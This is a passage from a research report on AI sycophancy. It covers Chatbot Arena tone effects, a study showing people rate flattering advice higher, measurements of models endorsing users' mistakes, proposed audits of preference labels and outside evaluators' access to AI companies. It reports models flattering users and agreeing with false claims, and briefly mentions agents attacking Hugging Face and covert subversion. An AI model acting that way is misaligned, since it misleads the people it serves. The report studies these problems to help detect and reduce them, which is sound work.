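The Arena version was therefore more enthusiastic in at least 95% of the pairs. Differences this large are unlikely to be accidental, and they suggest what Meta expected voters to reward, although the company has not published how it tuned the model. Neither compliments nor agreement is among the five largest differences, but both could still have differed a great deal. Agreement in particular can't score highly when most prompts offer nothing to agree with.

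Voters rewarded a cheerful tone, though perhaps less than the Maverick episode suggests. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort Arena responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user had written. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive ones beat them 59% of the time. Negative responses, including mildly critical ones, beat neutral ones only 36% of the time.

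Cheerful responses may also be longer and better formatted, so Chen and colleagues added length and formatting to a regression that had included only tone and emojis. The coefficient for a very positive tone fell from 0.042 to 0.029, so about a third of the apparent effect of tone came from features that tend to accompany it. The coefficient for length was 0.238, which suggests a much stronger influence, although the features may not be on comparable scales. Emojis had a slightly negative coefficient, so Maverick's emojis probably did little to help it. After these adjustments, the Arena version of Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

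Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which is a reason not to equate a positive tone with flattery. Chen and colleagues think this result reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. Voters seem to reward lively responses that do what they asked. The analysis still suggests that corrections may lose votes because of their tone. A flat, factual correction starts at a disadvantage against a cheerful response, whether or not the voter minds being corrected. A company that trains on such votes could reduce this disadvantage by adjusting for tone, but the adjustment wouldn't affect a calmly worded response that endorses a false claim.

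### How people rate advice that takes their side

Users of a live product choose whether to rate its responses and what to discuss with it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to sycophantic or critical advice. Its three experiments had 2,405 participants in total, all living in the United States.

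In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the writer of a Reddit post about a conflict with another person. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had said the opposite. Participants read either a reply that took the writer's side or one that agreed with the Reddit users. The second experiment also varied whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI model. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

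The table shows how much higher participants rated the sycophantic advice. Quality and willingness to return are on a scale from 1 to 7, and the two kinds of trust are on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality | Would use again | Trust in its ability | Trust in its morals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Imagined conflict, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +0.68 | +0.68 |
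| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +0.43 | +0.45 |

The same advice made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live chats, for instance, they rated themselves about one point higher on the seven-point scale of how right they had been. People therefore gave higher ratings to advice that probably served them worse, at least in the imagined conflicts where outsiders had judged the writer to be at fault.

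We can convert these averages into an approximate preference rate. The 95% interval for quality in the live chats runs from 0.27 to 0.66, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points within each group. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, then about 59% of the time, a random participant who received sycophantic advice would rate it higher than a random participant who received critical advice would rate theirs. Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable response at the same rate, but the match is partly a coincidence because the experiment differed in two ways. It contrasted approval with condemnation, a far bigger difference than most pairs of responses contain, and it compared ratings from different people, which vary for many reasons unrelated to the advice.

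The critical version is also the main reason for caution. The researchers did not include a neutral adviser, partly because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The ratings may therefore reflect participants' dislike of being condemned more than their enjoyment of being flattered. In the live chats, the condemnation may even have been unfair, because the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and the critical model disapproved without anyone establishing who was at fault. A participant who had behaved well would have had good reason to rate it poorly. A tactful adviser who acknowledged the participant's feelings before disagreeing might have lost much less in the ratings, or nothing.

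The live chats are also weak evidence against the idea that people mind criticism more when the problem is their own. If that were true, we would expect a larger effect on quality in the live chats, but the effect was smaller than in either experiment with imagined conflicts. The evidence is weak because an eight-round conversation differs in many ways from a single written reply.

According to the preprint of the same study, participants described the sycophantic and critical models as objective, fair or unbiased about equally often. If people can't tell when an assistant is flattering them, a company can't solve the problem by telling users to give honest ratings. Each participant saw only one kind of advice, so the experiments don't show whether seeing a more candid answer alongside it would have changed the rating.

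This evidence about users dates from late 2025 or earlier. Public discussion of sycophancy since then may have made some people more suspicious of flattery, but no measurements of user reactions from 2026 have been published.

### What released models reveal about their data

Companies keep their labels private, and their models' behavior is only indirect evidence of what those labels contain. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that, in tests between March and August 2025, 11 models from seven developers took the writer's side in 51% of Reddit conflicts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The GPT-4o tested was the November 2024 version, so OpenAI's model was already telling some people at fault that they were in the right before the April 2025 update added a new ratings signal.

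Few measurements follow one trait across several generations of models. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Chatbot Arena prompts to models released over about a year, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.7, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each response with GPT-4o's. The three families came to compliment users at similar levels but still differed in other ways, such as their use of bold and italics. The companies presumably use different labels, so the convergence could mean that they were steering their models towards a similar standard. It does not show how often the models falsely agree with users, because a model can stop praising questions while still endorsing the mistakes in them.

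Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI's own test scores for sycophancy fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5. According to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the University of Cincinnati reported in November 2026 that models would repeat obvious falsehoods after enough pressure from a user, but added that companies had since made substantial changes. But in Anthropic's feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 that month, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal questions.

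Even a clear fall in sycophancy would not show that the labels had improved, because a system prompt can change a model's behaviour without retraining. OpenAI used one to reduce much of the harm from the April update within days, before it had finished restoring the old model. In the live-chat experiment, the researchers made the same model flattering or critical by changing its instructions, although both versions had learned from the same preference data.

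Changes to training can also hide a bias in the labels. Suppose a company's labels favor false agreement, and the company cancels that preference with a penalty like the one Shapira and colleagues calculate. Someone who tests only the finished model can't tell whether the labels were neutral to begin with.

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised changes that make the two explanations hard to separate. It said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which could make its labels less favourable to flattery. It also said it would change its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. GPT-5's lower scores came after both promises, and after OpenAI had started using a sycophancy score as a reward in training. GPT-5 could therefore have improved even if the ratings still favoured agreement as much as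 they had in April.

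## Studies that could settle the question

Someone with access to a developer's preference labels, such as OpenAI's ratings, could audit them to find out whether they still favour agreement. This would be the most direct study, but it couldn't show why the labels favour agreement or how much they change a model. A relabelling experiment, a comparison of trained models and a test that removes one source of labels from a real pipeline could answer those questions. Outsiders could run the first two without any company's help.

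### An audit of private labels

A developer could audit its own preference pairs much as Meta's researchers audited public ones, and publish only the results. The auditor would draw a random sample from each source of labels, such as experts, AI labellers and users. A grader model would then assess the user's claims and both responses, and the auditor would fit a regression such as

log odds that response A wins = a × D + b × D × M + controls

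D is +1 if A agrees with the user more than B does, −1 if it agrees less and 0 for a tie. M is 1 if the user's claim needs correction and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient a is the effect of agreement when the user is right, and a + b is its effect when the user is wrong. With the controls held equal, the more agreeable response wins 52.5% of the time if a + b is 0.10, and 58.8% if it is 0.36.

If a + b were clearly above zero, the worrying part of the 2023 finding would hold for that developer's labels. A positive a alone wouldn't show this, because labellers ought to prefer agreement with a correct claim. A confidence interval for a + b that lies below zero, or so close to zero that any remaining preference is negligible, would be evidence that the finding doesn't carry over. A statistically insignificant result could just mean that the sample was too small.

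The main confound is that agreeable responses also tend to be warmer, longer and less likely to refuse, so the audit needs to control for those features. It shouldn't control for truthfulness, because a response that endorses a false claim is less truthful by definition, and holding truthfulness constant would remove the comparison the audit is meant to make.

Thumbs-up ratings and hearts each apply to a single response rather than a pair. The auditor could compare ratings of responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user, in conversations matched on topic and on the user's mood before the response. But the auditor could never be sure of having matched everything that matters, so an audit of ratings would be weaker evidence than an audit of pairs.

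Either the developer's staff or outside evaluators working on its premises could do this. Meta is well placed because its researchers wrote the grader and it has private data to grade. An outsider should draw the sample and choose the analysis method beforehand, so that the company can't pick whichever sample or method makes it look best.

### How many pairs the audit needs

Suppose the more agreeable response really wins a share p of the pairs in which one response agrees more than the other. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a preference (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (5% significance). Leaving the controls aside, the number of differing pairs they need is

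n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For the 58.8% found in hh-rlhf, n is about 250. For Community Alignment's 52.5% it is about 3,100, because halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Tied pairs contribute nothing, so with Community Alignment's tie rate of about 70% the auditor would have to grade about 10,400 pairs to find 3,100 that differ.

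A sample of 3,100 differing pairs would also make a negative result useful. The 95% confidence interval would extend less than 2 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so a result of 50% would rule out a preference of 52.5% or more.

Those totals cover claims of every kind. Restricting the test to claims that need correction raises them considerably, because most pairs then drop out. Only about 36% of the hh-rlhf examples that Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled contained a claim, and in only about 15% of those did one response agree inappropriately while the other didn't. The number of pairs to draw is therefore

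N = n / (0.36 × 0.15)

By this calculation, detecting a 52.5% preference requires about 57,000 pairs, and detecting the 58% preference for inappropriate agreement measured in hh-rlhf requires about 5,500. Large developers have enough data for either test, but an evaluator allowed to see only a small sample may not.

Two complications increase the numbers further. If the grader picks the wrong response as the more agreeable one in a fifth of differing pairs, a true preference of 52.5% looks like 51.5%, and the required number of differing pairs rises from 3,100 to about 8,700. The labels may also not be independent. Shared working conditions, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, can reduce the effective sample size, and so can relying on a few people for most of the labels. If k annotators each judge m pairs and the correlation between one person's choices is ρ, then

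effective sample size = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

This can't exceed k/ρ, however large m becomes. With 20 annotators and a correlation of 0.02, the limit is 1,000, too few to detect a 52.5% preference among such annotators in general. The limit matters less if the question is only what one dataset rewards, since a model trains on those labels regardless of who made them.

A developer could examine this better than outsiders can. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available to researchers often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, and they usually leave out workload, breaks and what the rater had seen earlier. The developer or its labelling contractor may have those records.

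### One set of pairs, several kinds of judge

Researchers could isolate the effect of the judges by having crowdworkers, experts without a rubric, experts with a rubric, and AI labellers with that same rubric compare the same pairs of responses. MultiPref did part of this, but its experts qualified by education, and nobody determined in advance whether the users' claims were right.

The researchers would start with claims in a few fields, such as medicine, programming and law, and have independent specialists decide which need correction. For each claim, they would write one response that agrees and another that corrects or qualifies it, keeping the two similar in length and warmth. About half of the claims should be correct, because otherwise a judge who just prefers contradiction would seem good at detecting flattery.

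Comparing neighbouring groups then isolates one change at a time. Comparing crowdworkers with experts who have no rubric shows the effect of expertise, comparing the two expert groups shows the effect of the rubric, and comparing experts with AI labellers who use the same rubric shows the effect of replacing people. The finding would carry over if the newer kinds of judge also chose false agreement more often than the correction. If they reliably chose the correction while crowdworkers didn't, that would be good evidence that it doesn't carry over.

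This study would be fairly small. Distinguishing a group that prefers false agreement 58.8% of the time from one that prefers it 52.5% of the time would take about 970 judgements per group, or about 3,900 for all four, compared with roughly 40,000 human judgements in MultiPref. The researchers would still need many different annotators in each group, for the reason given above.

The main confound is that every judge reads replies to someone else's claim, whereas chatbot users read replies to their own. As a partial remedy, researchers could survey annotators' beliefs about each subject weeks earlier, among many unrelated questions. They could then compare how annotators judge replies to false claims they believe and replies to false claims they reject. This would also test the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that labels favour agreement most when the rater holds the user's misconception.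 The survey wouldn't reproduce the feelings of someone asking about a real quarrel. Pay, time limits and workload should be the same for all the human groups.

Any university or nonprofit that can afford expert annotators could run the experiment without a company's data, though using a company's real rubric would make the results more relevant. Moonshot's published rules for Kimi K2 would be a good rubric to start with.

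### The same model trained on each set of labels

Different labels may still produce similar models, and Blank and colleagues found that labels that look neutral can make a model give in more easily. To measure the effect on the model, researchers would train copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same pairs with each group's labels, then test every copy on the same prompts. They would also test the original checkpoint and a copy trained on randomly assigned labels, since some of the change may come from the responses or the training procedure rather than the labelers' choices.

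The third and most important claim about the 2023 finding would hold for expert or AI labels if models trained on those labels agreed with false statements more often than both controls did, but not if only crowdworkers' labels had this effect.

Researchers could fit a separate reward model to each group's labels, then optimise the same starting model against each one. This experiment would need more labels than the relabelling study, but perhaps not a huge number, since Nvidia trained a useful reward model on about 7,000 carefully filtered pairs.

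The main confound is the strength of optimisation. Under identical training settings, an AI labeller might seem to cause more sycophancy than human labellers only because its labels are more consistent overall, which moves the model further from its starting checkpoint. The researchers should therefore compare the models twice, once after identical training and once when each has moved equally far from that checkpoint.

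These studies also need several training runs per set of labels. With about 3,300 test prompts, the number Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, a difference of less than about 3 points between two models is hard to distinguish from sampling error. More prompts would reduce that error but not the variation between training runs.

The Allen Institute for AI, Hugging Face or a well-funded university group could run this comparison on small open models. The result might not hold for a leading commercial model, which probably agrees with far fewer plain falsehoods before preference training begins.

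### Removing one source from a production pipeline

Only a developer can test how a source of labels affects its own product. It would retrain a model without that source, such as thumbs-up ratings, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the two versions agree with false claims. If the version trained without the ratings did so less often, that would mean the ratings had been increasing false agreement. No change or a rise would be evidence against that effect.

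A rise is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose the developer keeps the total weight on all sources constant. Let m be the average lead that the whole mixture of rewards gives to agreement with a false claim, s the lead given by the source being removed, and w that source's share of the weight. Removing it changes the average lead by

w × (m − s) / (1 − w)

This is negative only if the source favours agreement more than the mixture does. For example, suppose ratings make up half of the weight and give agreement a lead of 0.1, while the other sources give it a lead of 0.3. Removing the ratings raises the average lead from 0.2 to 0.3, so the model would probably become more sycophantic even though the ratings favoured agreement. The developer can avoid this by leaving the weights of the other sources unchanged, but optimisation would then be weaker overall.

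A direct penalty for sycophancy is the main confound, because it can hide the effect of any source of preference data. The developer should run the comparison both with and without the penalty. Memory should also be the same in both versions. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, more than twice the effect of their rubrics.

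METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has proposed something similar for other failures. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, METR called for independent investigations into questions such as whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would require deep access to models and training data.

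Meta may already have most of what it needs for a cheaper version. If it kept the answers from its experiment with hearts, or the models themselves, it could now measure false agreement in them with its newer grader.

### What outside evaluators may see

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them.

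Training appears to be within scope. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that such evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. That is not a promise that METR will examine preference labels. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge and argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only such authority as the company could revoke. An audit with a fixed sample and public code would partly answer this objection because readers would rely less on the evaluator's judgement, though they would still have to trust the company to hand over the right data.

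OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which assessors may see "training and evaluation data" where their particular evaluation needs it. The evaluations themselves have other aims:

| Assessor | What it will assess | Access relevant to training |
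|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether training encourages this | "Relevant training data", training checkpoints and records of training interventions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, responses generated in training and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |
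| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

Apollo Research comes closest to having what a label audit needs. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, which is enough staff and time to study training incentives. But they are studying whether training rewards subversion, and the data for that may not include ratings of personal advice. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies. If the records include the reward for each response, METR could check whether agreeing with a mistaken user was rewarded more than correcting one.

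Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* doesn't list preference data among the materials that Transluce's staff will see over six weeks. The staff may request more materials and will report what OpenAI refuses, but they can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Evaluators may also have trouble finding out who made the labels and how much weight they had, and the labels are of limited use without that information. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even if an employee explains, for instance,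 the weight on thumbs-up ratings, Apollo Research can't publish the explanation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently.

The other risk is that the company may redact the results. METR's evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. A company should be more willing to release a few coefficients than a description of a training method, especially if it agrees before the audit to publish them whatever they are.

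### What the European Commission may request

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to compel providers of general-purpose AI models to supply information under the EU's AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists technical documentation and summaries of training data among the things the Commission can demand. The legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* also covers "any additional information" needed to assess the provider's compliance with the Act.

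The Commission could presumably request preference labels, or an audit of them, as additional information, but only if they bear on a duty in the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* summary, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, so an interest in sycophancy alone wouldn't be enough. The Commission would probably have to argue that the labels matter for a systemic risk, such as a widely used model reinforcing its users' delusions.

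The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the information isn't sufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The European Commission's *Article 92* summary adds that it may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through programming interfaces or other technical means. Experts with that access could measure a model's sycophancy very well, but they would still need the labels, or a retrained model, to find its cause. A successful request would also give the data to a regulator, which might not publish it.

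### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep this data private. Anthropic describes training information as commercially sensitive and says some safety information could help malicious actors. Good labels are expensive, and a rival could gain much of their value by training on them. User privacy is another likely reason, since the conversations that matter most for sycophancy are often about health, relationships or beliefs. Contracts with labelling firms or annotators may also limit what a developer can share, although these contracts are rarely public.

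| Study | Trade secrets | User privacy | Contractors' terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of private labels | Coefficients reveal little, but a breakdown by source shows which sources the company uses | Conversations stay inside the company | Outside evaluators may need permission |
| Relabelling experiment | Avoided | Avoided with newly written prompts | Avoided with newly recruited annotators |
| Comparison of trained models | Avoided with open models | Avoided with the same new prompts | Avoided with the same new labels |
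| Removal from a production pipeline | Reveals that the company uses the source, and roughly what it does | Conversations stay inside the company | Probably a minor problem, since the company already uses the labels |

Researchers learn the least about any particular company's data from studies that don't require confidential information. A developer could make these studies more informative about its own data without releasing any labels. It could publish the rubric it gives to experts and AI labellers, and the rough shares of its prompts that concern code, facts and personal advice, so that outside researchers could design their experiments to match.
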